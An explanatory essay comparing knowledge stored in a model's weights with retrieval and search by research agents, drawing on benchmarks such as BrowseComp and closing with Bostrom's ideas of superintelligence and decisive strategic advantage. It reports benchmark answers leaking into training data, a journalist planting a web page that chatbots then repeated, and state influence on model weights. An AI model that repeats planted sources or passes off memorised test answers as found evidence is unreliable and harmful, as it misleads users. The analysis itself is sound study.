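The experiment was simpler than a real search because each query returned a single artificial document. Three people checked a sample of 50 documents and agreed with the intended label 96 per cent of the time for trustworthiness and 86 per cent for truth. The GPT-5 systems were small versions of a 2025 model, and current leading models may judge sources better.

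### The costs of weights and retrieval

Retrieval reduces the number of parameters a model needs but adds text for it to read. The computation for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a question and its answer take 250 tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that answers from memory needs about as much computation as a model with 7 billion that also reads 2,000 tokens of passages (70 × 250 = 17,500, against 7 × 2,250 = 15,750). More searching can require more computation without improving the answer. In the fusion study, one search system used 3.4 times as many tokens as the other, but their scores with Gemma 4 differed by less than a point.

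Retrieval has a clear advantage when facts change. If the regulator raises its fee, someone can replace one page in the library. Changing a fact in the weights takes more training, which can damage other knowledge. *In-Cell Learning* reports that after five later updates, a model retained only 19.3 per cent of the first set of facts it had learned. Repeating some of the earlier material during each update raised this to 84.8 per cent. After any update to the weights, earlier safety tests and benchmark results also describe a previous version of the model.

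The Los Alamos researchers also trained a model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on a million worked questions. This raised its score on the fusion questions by 10.7 points overall but made its answers to 53 of the 250 questions worse. Extra training, like retrieval, can evidently cause a model to get questions wrong that it previously got right.

Some researchers are trying to store large document collections in a model's weights while keeping recall fast. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, trained a model on about 170,000 news articles from after its training cutoff and taught it to recall a relevant passage before answering. The model was as accurate as strong retrieval systems and ran 3 to 19 times faster. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, got a smaller benefit by attaching a separate memory of 1.5 billion parameters to a frozen model.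 Its average score across five sets of questions rose from 32.8 to 34.5 per cent. Such methods are better suited to a stable collection that people consult constantly than to information that changes, such as a fee updated every year.

With retrieval, the system can also show which passages it gave the model. Models can sometimes name a source from memory, but not reliably. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) tested whether models could produce the web address of the right page for a query without searching. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each ranked the correct address first about 37 per cent of the time and identified the right website about 52 per cent of the time. For new queries in the sample, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 8.4 per cent.

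However, a list of retrieved pages doesn't prove that the answer came from them. The systems that answered HotpotQA questions correctly when given false documents could cite those documents, but the documents didn't support their answers. If the farmer's model quotes a fee and links to the regulator's page, she still has to open the page to check whether the fee is there.

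## How deep research agents use stored knowledge

When software fetches documents only once, before the model answers, a bad query can ruin the answer. A deep research agent can try again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. It also has many more opportunities to use the model's stored knowledge, because the model decides at every step what to look for next.

### Where stored knowledge enters the loop

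Suppose the farmer finds a rusted turbine in a ruined mill on her land and wants to know who made it and whether a manual survives. She tells an agent that it has a drum of long curved blades, a few letters of the maker's name and a date in the 1930s.

The agent has read nothing yet, so its starting hypothesis comes from its weights, which associate a drum of curved blades with the crossflow turbine. To write a query, it needs words that a useful page might contain, such as "Bánki turbine", another name for the same machine. When it reads the results, it has to tell water turbines from crossflow fans, which have a similar shape. If no page matches the letters on the casing, it has to revise its hypothesis, and the alternatives it considers depend on which other manufacturers and countries it associates with such machines. To decide when to stop, it also needs some idea of what would count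 as proof.

A good guess can greatly shorten a search, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. If 1,000 firms could have made a particular turbine and each takes a minute to check, an agent that goes through them in random order will need about eight hours on average. If its stored knowledge narrows the list to 20 firms, including the right one, it will need about ten minutes. But if the right firm isn't among the 20, the agent will spend 20 minutes ruling them out, and may then keep looking for evidence that one of them made the turbine.

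### Questions that are hard to find and easy to check

OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers, in 2025 to test this kind of search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that asks for a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another has a doctorate. The answer is a work on the science of bread-making. No single clue makes a useful search, but someone who thinks of bread can check the idea fairly quickly.

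People find these questions very hard. In the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, they solved 30 per cent of the questions from BrowseComp, and they had to spend at least two hours on a question before they could give up.

Models now do about three times as well. Steel.dev, which tracks developers' published scores, lists 77.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and 92.2 per cent for four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in parallel in July 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4 for a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent. OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models, ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 in August with a limit of 25 search turns and measured 89.0 per cent.

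These scores don't show how the agents reached their answers. An agent may have worked out the answer from the evidence it found, or recalled the answer and looked for a page to confirm it. It may also have come across the answer in a copy of the test. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data.

### Separating the search engine from the model

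Chen and colleagues replaced the live web with a fixed library so they could change the search engine and the model independently. Student annotators spent more than 400 hours verifying supporting documents for BrowseComp questions, and the researchers kept the 830 questions for which the annotators could verify a full set. The library holds about 100,000 documents. On average, each question has 6 documents with evidence and 76 that turned up in related searches but don't support the answer.

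They then tested each model with no search, with keyword search and with semantic search:

| Model | No search | Keyword search | Semantic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% |

The better search engine raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and GPT-4.1's by 21, with no change to either model's stored knowledge. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5 per cent of the questions, which suggests that its difficulty is mostly in finding the evidence rather than understanding it.

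The smaller Qwen3-32B also had more trouble with searching than with reading. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that it answered 83.3 per cent of questions when given the supporting documents. GPT-4.1 leads it by 25 points when both models have to search but by only 10 when both are given the documents, so about 15 of the 25 points come from finding the documents. Some of the other 10 arise because the documents for 6 per cent of the questions were too long for Qwen3-32B's context.

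Stored knowledge probably accounts for some of those 15 points, but the number of searches may account for more. GPT-4.1 ran nearly nine searches per question, and Qwen3-32B ran fewer than one. A model can score much higher when it searches more, even with the same weights. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B ran about 2 searches per question and answered 24.9 per cent correctly. At high effort, it ran 18 and answered 42.9 per cent correctly. A version with only 20 billion parameters reached 34.6 per cent at high effort, 9.7 points above the larger model at low effort.

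GPT-5 leads gpt-oss-120B by 27 points with semantic search and by 23 points with no search, so much of its advantage may come from questions it could already answer. However, Chen and colleagues warn that GPT-5 and o3 may have trained on BrowseComp. If so, their scores without search partly reflect stored test answers, which would not help someone asking a different question. The researchers also used o3 to propose the supporting documents, which may have favoured o3.

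### Answers without any searching

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) directly examines how much agents rely on stored knowledge. It first tested six recent models, most of them openly available Chinese ones, without any tools. They still answered between 20.4 and 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp questions.

These figures make the models look a little better than they are, because each had four attempts and needed to be right only once. If every question were equally hard, a model that scored 44.5 per cent over four attempts would be right about 14 per cent of the time on a single attempt (1 − 0.86⁴ ≈ 0.45). Some questions are much easier than others, so the true single-attempt rate is probably higher. The models were also told to make their best guess when uncertain.

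A model that answers correctly without tools may have memorised the question, but it may instead know about the bread publication or know enough about the clues to work out a likely candidate. The researchers therefore treat the closed-book score as a measure of how much of the test a model's general knowledge covers.

MiniMax M2.5 had stored far more of the relevant knowledge than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but this made little difference once both could search:

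| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp without tools, best of four attempts | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| BrowseComp with tools, best of four attempts | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Questions about recent facts, with tools, average attempt | 28.0% | 38.3% |

MiniMax M2.5's lead shrank from 24 points to 3 when the models could search. Search largely substituted for stored knowledge here, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro could look up much of what MiniMax M2.5 could recall. On questions about recent facts, which neither model had stored, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led by 10 points. MiniMax M2.5 seems to be the weaker searcher, and its stored knowledge had made up for this on the other questions.

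### Searching when the evidence is missing

The researchers next gave six models the library from *BrowseComp-Plus* but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models could still search, but found only irrelevant or superficially relevant pages. They scored 6.2 per cent on average, about a quarter of the 26.1 per cent they scored when they had no search tool and made their best guess. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 per cent and Kimi-K2.6 from 25.5 to 2.3.

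*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own ideas, and lose direction when they find no confirmation. That is plausible, and it fits the *DeepStress* experiments, where irrelevant documents harmed Search-R1's performance. But the closed-book and search tests also gave models different instructions. The closed-book test told them to commit to a candidate answer, while the search test used the usual instructions to check information against credible sources and note any uncertainty. An agent that follows the search instructions should begin to doubt an answer it can't support.

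The scoring also gives an admission of failure the same score as a wrong answer. If the farmer's agent finds no trace of the firm it first suspected, the farmer would rather be told that than get a confident guess. So the low score overstates the harm if agents often admitted failure, but not if they took wrong answers from misleading pages.

The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than a page it had retrieved. The share passed 60 per cent in later rounds. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the models used it only 25 to 32 per cent of the time. The researchers counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds, so they may have missed later uses.

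An agent can reasonably draw a query from the model's own knowledge. If the farmer's agent searches for "Bánki turbine" before any page has mentioned the term, it is doing what a knowledgeable engineer would do. The rise in such queries in later rounds is more worrying, because by then the agent has read more pages and should have more leads to follow. An agent that keeps searching from its own knowledge while overlooking two-thirds of the useful evidence is relying too much on its first ideas.

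### Facts from the last 90 days

To test how models search when they have no stored answer, the researchers needed facts that models were unlikely to have learned. They drew on six regularly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and chose obscure events whose details were unlikely to change. Annotators turned these into questions that took several steps to answer. Three other people tried each question, and the researchers dropped any that someone solved within half an hour. They also dropped questions that older pages could answer.

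One question describes a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026. It then asks when a flaw of the same type, with a severity score 0.7 points higher, occurred in an email marketing tool. A model may well have learned about the older flaw, but it has to identify the new one first to know which older flaw the question refers to.

Without tools, all 11 models in this part of the study scored below 2 per cent. With search, they averaged 36 per cent, compared with 64 per cent on BrowseComp. The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* gives the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the results for individual models show drops of 14 to 36 points. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 43.2 per cent. DeepSeek v3.2 had the smallest drop and rose from last to second among the seven open models.

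On BrowseComp, the agents answered some questions within a few turns, presumably because they already suspected the answer. When the questions were about recent facts, the agents answered few of them that quickly, and the typical search was longer.

People solved about the same share of questions in both sets, so harder questions probably don't explain the fall. But leaked answers may have raised scores on BrowseComp, and the search service all the agents used may cover new pages less well than old ones. So some of the fall may have nothing to do with stored knowledge.

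The researchers didn't test any of the models that have passed 90 per cent on BrowseComp. They also didn't let agents summarise or discard old material as their contexts filled up, which many commercial systems do. Newer systems would probably score higher on both sets. The questions will become easier to answer from memory as training cutoffs advance. Claude Fable 5.1, with its June 2026 cutoff, may already have learned some facts that were new to every model in the study.

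### Larger models search better even without the answers

Wang and colleagues built *EvoBrowseComp* with a largely automatic process so they can replace old questions each year. It has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, and the answers depend on information from 2026. Six people with web browsers and no AI help solved 22 per cent of the questions they tried within two hours each.

Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2 per cent of the English questions with tools and 9.0 per cent without them. With tools, it did about twice as well as people, even though it could seldom recall the answers. This is good evidence that agents don't merely confirm what they have stored.

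The study also compared Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. On the English questions, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 25.0 per cent with tools, and the 397-billion-parameter model scored 42.0 per cent. Without tools, both scored less than 3 per cent. The larger model was much better at finding answers that neither had stored. It may have known more background facts and better search terms, or it may have reasoned better, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

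Some low scores in this study reflect its limit on tool calls more than the models' ability. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5 per cent on the English set with high reasoning effort but 16.5 per cent with maximum effort, when it exceeded the limit on three-quarters of the questions. The automatic process also makes mistakes. People checked half of the questions, and 88 per cent of those passed every test of accuracy and clarity.

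### Whether stored knowledge inflates the scores

*LiveBrowseComp* calls the agents' reliance on what they already know "Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence" and treats it as a defect. On this view, stored knowledge raises scores on old questions without making the agent better at discovering things, and this weakness shows when the facts are new. The opposite view is that stored knowledge makes search effective, because an agent without it would not know what to look for.

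The criticism is right about the test. An agent that scores 91 per cent on BrowseComp won't necessarily find 91 per cent of equally obscure facts from last month. Anyone who wants an agent to follow current regulations or newly disclosed software flaws should expect a considerably lower success rate.

But most questions aren't about last month. If the farmer's agent correctly guesses who made her 1930s turbine and then finds a catalogue that confirms it, she gets a sourced answer sooner. Guessing before searching harms her only if the guess is wrong and the agent won't abandon it, or if it is right and the agent abandons it too easily. The experiment with missing evidence suggests that the second failure was common in models from early 2026.

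Agents can often search more to make up for answers they haven't stored. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly caught up with MiniMax M2.5 by doing this. Steel.dev also lists a BrowseComp score of 84.0 per cent for AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It could take up to 1,500 turns per question. A model of that size should store far fewer obscure facts than the leading models, yet AREX-2 scored within 8 points of GPT-6 Astra. Its developers may have trained it on similar questions, and leaked answers may also have helped it, so the real gap could be wider.

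Background knowledge, such as how databases describe software flaws, is harder for search to replace, and none of these experiments removes it. The Qwen3.5 results could mean that this knowledge is valuable, but they could also be due to a larger model's better reasoning. The evidence therefore supports the crutch view for stored answers, which search can largely replace, but doesn't show how much an agent would lose without its background knowledge.

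### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. If all the agents worked throughout, their total was nearly 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person. Stored knowledge presumably helped the agents recognise the resemblance, but the discovery also depended on the amount of searching, and no single agent could have done that much in a day.

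CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the agents more than the company's account suggested. The *New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic had already said it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. The enzyme system's function was still unknown in early October.

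The dispute is about the first step of the loop, deciding what is worth looking for. If people supplied the hypothesis, the agents contributed mainly speed and coverage, but if the agents formed it themselves, their stored knowledge of CRISPR probably contributed more. If the two findings match, a university team had already made the discovery without 950 agents, so searching on that scale saved time but wasn't necessary.

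## Whether search for everyone cancels the advantage of stored knowledge

If a small model that searches more can nearly match a large model that remembers more, broad stored knowledge might not matter for long in any contest. The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. Every side in the contest can use an AI that searches.
2. Such an AI can look up anything useful that another model has stored.
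3. Looking it up costs little.
4. Stored breadth therefore gives nobody a lasting edge.

The argument resembles an older one about computers. Carr (2003), in *IT doesn't matter, part 1*, argued that a resource gives a company an edge only while it is scarce. Railways and electric power briefly favoured companies that adopted them early, then became an ordinary cost of doing business. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* applies the same reasoning to AI. A lasting advantage has to come from something valuable, unique to its owner and hard to imitate, and AI is valuable but neither unique to one company nor hard to imitate. For example, if several start-ups build AI therapists on similar models, their products will perform about equally well, so the winner will need something else, such as better ways of reaching patients.

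All this applies to users of AI who are competing with each other. Electricity gives a factory no advantage over others that also have it, but the factory would close without it. The farmer isn't competing with anyone, so a model could help her a great deal even if all her neighbours had one.

### Whether all sides have the same AI

At any given moment, people don't all have access to the same models. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company published the model's system card. Anthropic then offered the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's sources described a debate about whether to keep future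 frontier models internal. One unreleased version of Claude had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

A defender of the argument can reply that such leads are short. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general index compiled by Epoch AI. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models to published tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

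A lag of a few months matters more if progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with a forecast of how much AI will multiply the pace of software research. In June 2028, the best internal models multiply it by 2.8, and models three months older multiply it by about 2. By May 2029, the figures are 1,700 and 84, a twentyfold difference for the same three-month lag. These numbers are speculative, but the gap would widen under any forecast in which the growth rate keeps rising.

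However, a company's secret model has probably trained on much the same books and web pages as its public one, so most of its advantage is likely to be in reasoning and skill rather than stored knowledge. The gap in stored knowledge may be widest between large models and those that people run at home. Epoch AI finds that models small enough for consumer hardware match the overall performance of frontier models within a year. But Li's results suggest that small models can't catch up on obscure facts this way, so their owners would have to rely on search for them.

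### Whether search is good enough and fast enough

A determined searcher could find nearly any single fact that a model has stored, but only after suspecting that it exists. Every current model probably has enough general knowledge to do this for pipe friction, but that is less likely for a construction that another field knows by a different name. Searching doesn't reliably supply the missing idea. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that after a failed search, agents often just rephrased the previous query.

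The time needed to look things up depends on how many lookups a task needs and whether they can run at the same time. Suppose a design involves 3,000 small choices, each of which depends on one fact. Recalling the facts at a tenth of a second each would take five minutes, while looking them up at 20 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. A hundred agents could cut the lookup time to ten minutes if the choices were independent, but extra agents wouldn't help if each choice depended on the one before.

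Some tasks leave no time for even one lookup. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can react at once, but the company can use its collective intelligence only if it has worked out procedures and incentives beforehand. Training is similar in that the slow work is finished before the model is asked a question.

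Web search is unavailable or unsuitable for some other tasks. An underwater vehicle may be out of contact, and a company with a secret project may not want a search provider to see its queries. Either could search a library stored on its own disks instead, since the 80 terabytes of training text in the earlier example would fit on a few large hard drives. Lack of web search therefore favours knowledge stored in the weights mainly when the equipment has to be small or the answer immediate. A library on a disk goes out of date, just as weights do.

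Speed can decide a contest even when both sides have the same model and documents. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 per release. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them as updates. Firefox's developers could have used the same model, but they would still have needed time to get the fixes to everyone.

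### Sources that an opponent can alter

The argument also depends on the documents being honest. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his own website ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A rival reporter then tried to displace him with a page of her own and failed, perhaps because other sites, including the BBC's, had by then mentioned his. Germain chose a subject on which there was nothing else to find, so the trick would be harder with pipe friction. It might work for a question about the best small turbine, because a manufacturer can publish its own ranking.

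Early evidence suggested that search made chatbots easier to fool. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots spread false information twice as often as they had a year earlier, according to a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The chatbots had gained web access during that year, but they had also begun to decline fewer questions, so search may not have been the main cause of the increase.

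Chatbots handled foreign propaganda better than search engines in one test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than search engines did. A search engine left a falsehood unchallenged if every relevant result on its first page repeated it. The AI summaries above the search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the results themselves.

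Stored knowledge probably helped indirectly. The falsehoods dated from December 2025 or later, so many models couldn't have learned the truth about them in training. But a model can learn which outlets a government controls. When asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

An opponent can also influence a model's weights. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, apparently because of the state's control over Chinese-language media. Influencing weights takes far more text and time than publishing one false web page, but it is also harder to undo. A search engine can drop a false page in a day, while a developer has to retrain or correct the model.

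### A library without a memory, and a memory without a library

Comparing two imaginary AI systems that reason equally well helps separate the value of memory from the value of search. The first, the amnesiac, remembers nothing about the world but has a perfect library of everything ever published and can take notes as it works. The second, the hermit, remembers everything published up to the day its training ended but cannot look anything up.

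The amnesiac still needs some knowledge to understand the documents. For example, anyone who understands the word "drought" already knows that streams can run dry.

Given a whole winter, the amnesiac would probably produce the better *design* for the farmer's power plant. It could start from a handbook's checklist, then confirm this year's rules and that a supplier still sells the pipe. The hermit would have a sound design by the afternoon, but might build it around a turbine that nobody makes any more.

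In an emergency diagnosis, a model with stored knowledge but no search has the advantage, because it can identify a rare disease at once from an odd combination of symptoms. A model with search but little stored knowledge has to look up each symptom and compare long lists of conditions, including lists for symptoms that turn out not to matter. It should eventually reach the same answer, and it might then find a treatment approved last month that is missing from the first model's stored knowledge.

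*Negotiation* also draws on both search and stored knowledge. A model with search but no stored knowledge can prepare by reading the other side's latest accounts and last week's prices. Once the talks begin, a model with stored knowledge but no search can judge an unexpected proposal in seconds, while the first model has to keep asking for a break to look things up. Notes would help it only with proposals it had foreseen.

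A model with stored knowledge but no search probably has its best chance against a model with only search in invention, at least when the invention joins two distant subjects, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's. A thousand specialities make 499,500 pairs. A search-only model that needed an hour to examine each pair would take 57 years, though a thousand copies could finish in three weeks. The model with stored knowledge has both subjects of every pair in memory, but it might still not connect them, since real models often miss such links.

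What the thought experiment shows depends largely on what the perfect library can do. If it only answers questions, the amnesiac still has to think of them. If it also provides a warning about narrow pipes to someone who asked only about turbines, it must contain the sort of associations that a model stores in its weights. In that case, the thought experiment would have moved the stored knowledge into the library, not shown that it is unnecessary.

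### How the edge depends on the rival

The uplift trials suggest that a person whose AI has both broad stored knowledge and search would have a large advantage in written work over a novice working alone with only a browser. The advantage in laboratory work appears smaller and is uncertain. If the novice gets the same AI, most of the advantage disappears, and the rest comes from skill in asking questions and noticing mistakes.

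A specialist is harder for an AI to outperform, except on problems that involve fields she never studied. Giving her the same AI would close much of the gap in those fields, and she would still have her own expertise.

A company with analysts already has much of an AI's breadth of knowledge, spread among its staff. If a dozen specialists need three weeks to answer a question together, a rival whose AI answers it in a day gains a lead of about three weeks. That could be enough to win a bidding war, but the lead wouldn't last once the company had similar AI. Barney and Reeves, who write about business strategy, expect generative AI to remove more competitive advantages than it creates, but also to amplify those that rivals can't copy. One such advantage might be twenty years of records of failed experiments, which aren't in any public model's weights or any search engine's index. An AI with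 broad general knowledge could help the company get more out of those records.

The knowledge stored in a public model probably gives its users the least advantage against a state, which can employ experts in almost every subject, keep secret archives and perhaps demand early access to unreleased models. A state's main weakness is that it is slow, because what one department knows may take months to reach another. An individual or a small company with a good model could sometimes act before a government had put together what it already knew.

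The strategic-irrelevance argument is most convincing when the rival is another AI. Leading models train on much of the same text, so their stored knowledge overlaps, and search can fill many of the remaining gaps. An advantage is then more likely to come from better reasoning, private data or running more copies. MIT Sloan Management Review expected residual human creativity to decide such contests, but that looks less certain now that AI is proving famous conjectures.

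### Superintelligence and decisive advantage

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

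Stored breadth doesn't fit neatly into speed, quality or collective superintelligence. It saves lookups, which makes a model faster. Compared with one person, a model that connects hydrology to medieval land law may seem to have a different quality of mind. Compared with a university, it looks more like a collective whose members don't need to meet to combine what they know. *Superintelligence 5* makes the related point that varied knowledge isn't unique to groups, because a single fast system could have it too.

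How much this helps depends on what limits institutions. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader argued that science produces far fewer important advances per scientist than it did in 1800 because researchers can't keep up with one another's work. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Putting all the literature in one mind could speed science up a great deal if the first reader is right, but would help much less if the second is.

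Bostrom says a collective superintelligence has to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. That includes companies and governments, so knowing more than any individual isn't enough.

A decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough to let its holder dominate the world, is even harder to gain. *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have provided one in the year 1000 might not today. Stored knowledge alone is very unlikely to provide one, because the holder would have to defeat states that have their own archives, experts and AI. A large lead in reasoning or in the number of copies might provide one, and broad stored knowledge would make that lead more useful.

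It can take much less capability to cause destruction than to dominate others. Someone who wants to release a plague, for example, only has to be capable enough to succeed once, not to outthink a government. Giving everyone the same AI removes one user's advantage over another but increases what each can do alone. Equal access protects the public only if defenders can use their own AI to prevent an attack or limit the damage in time.
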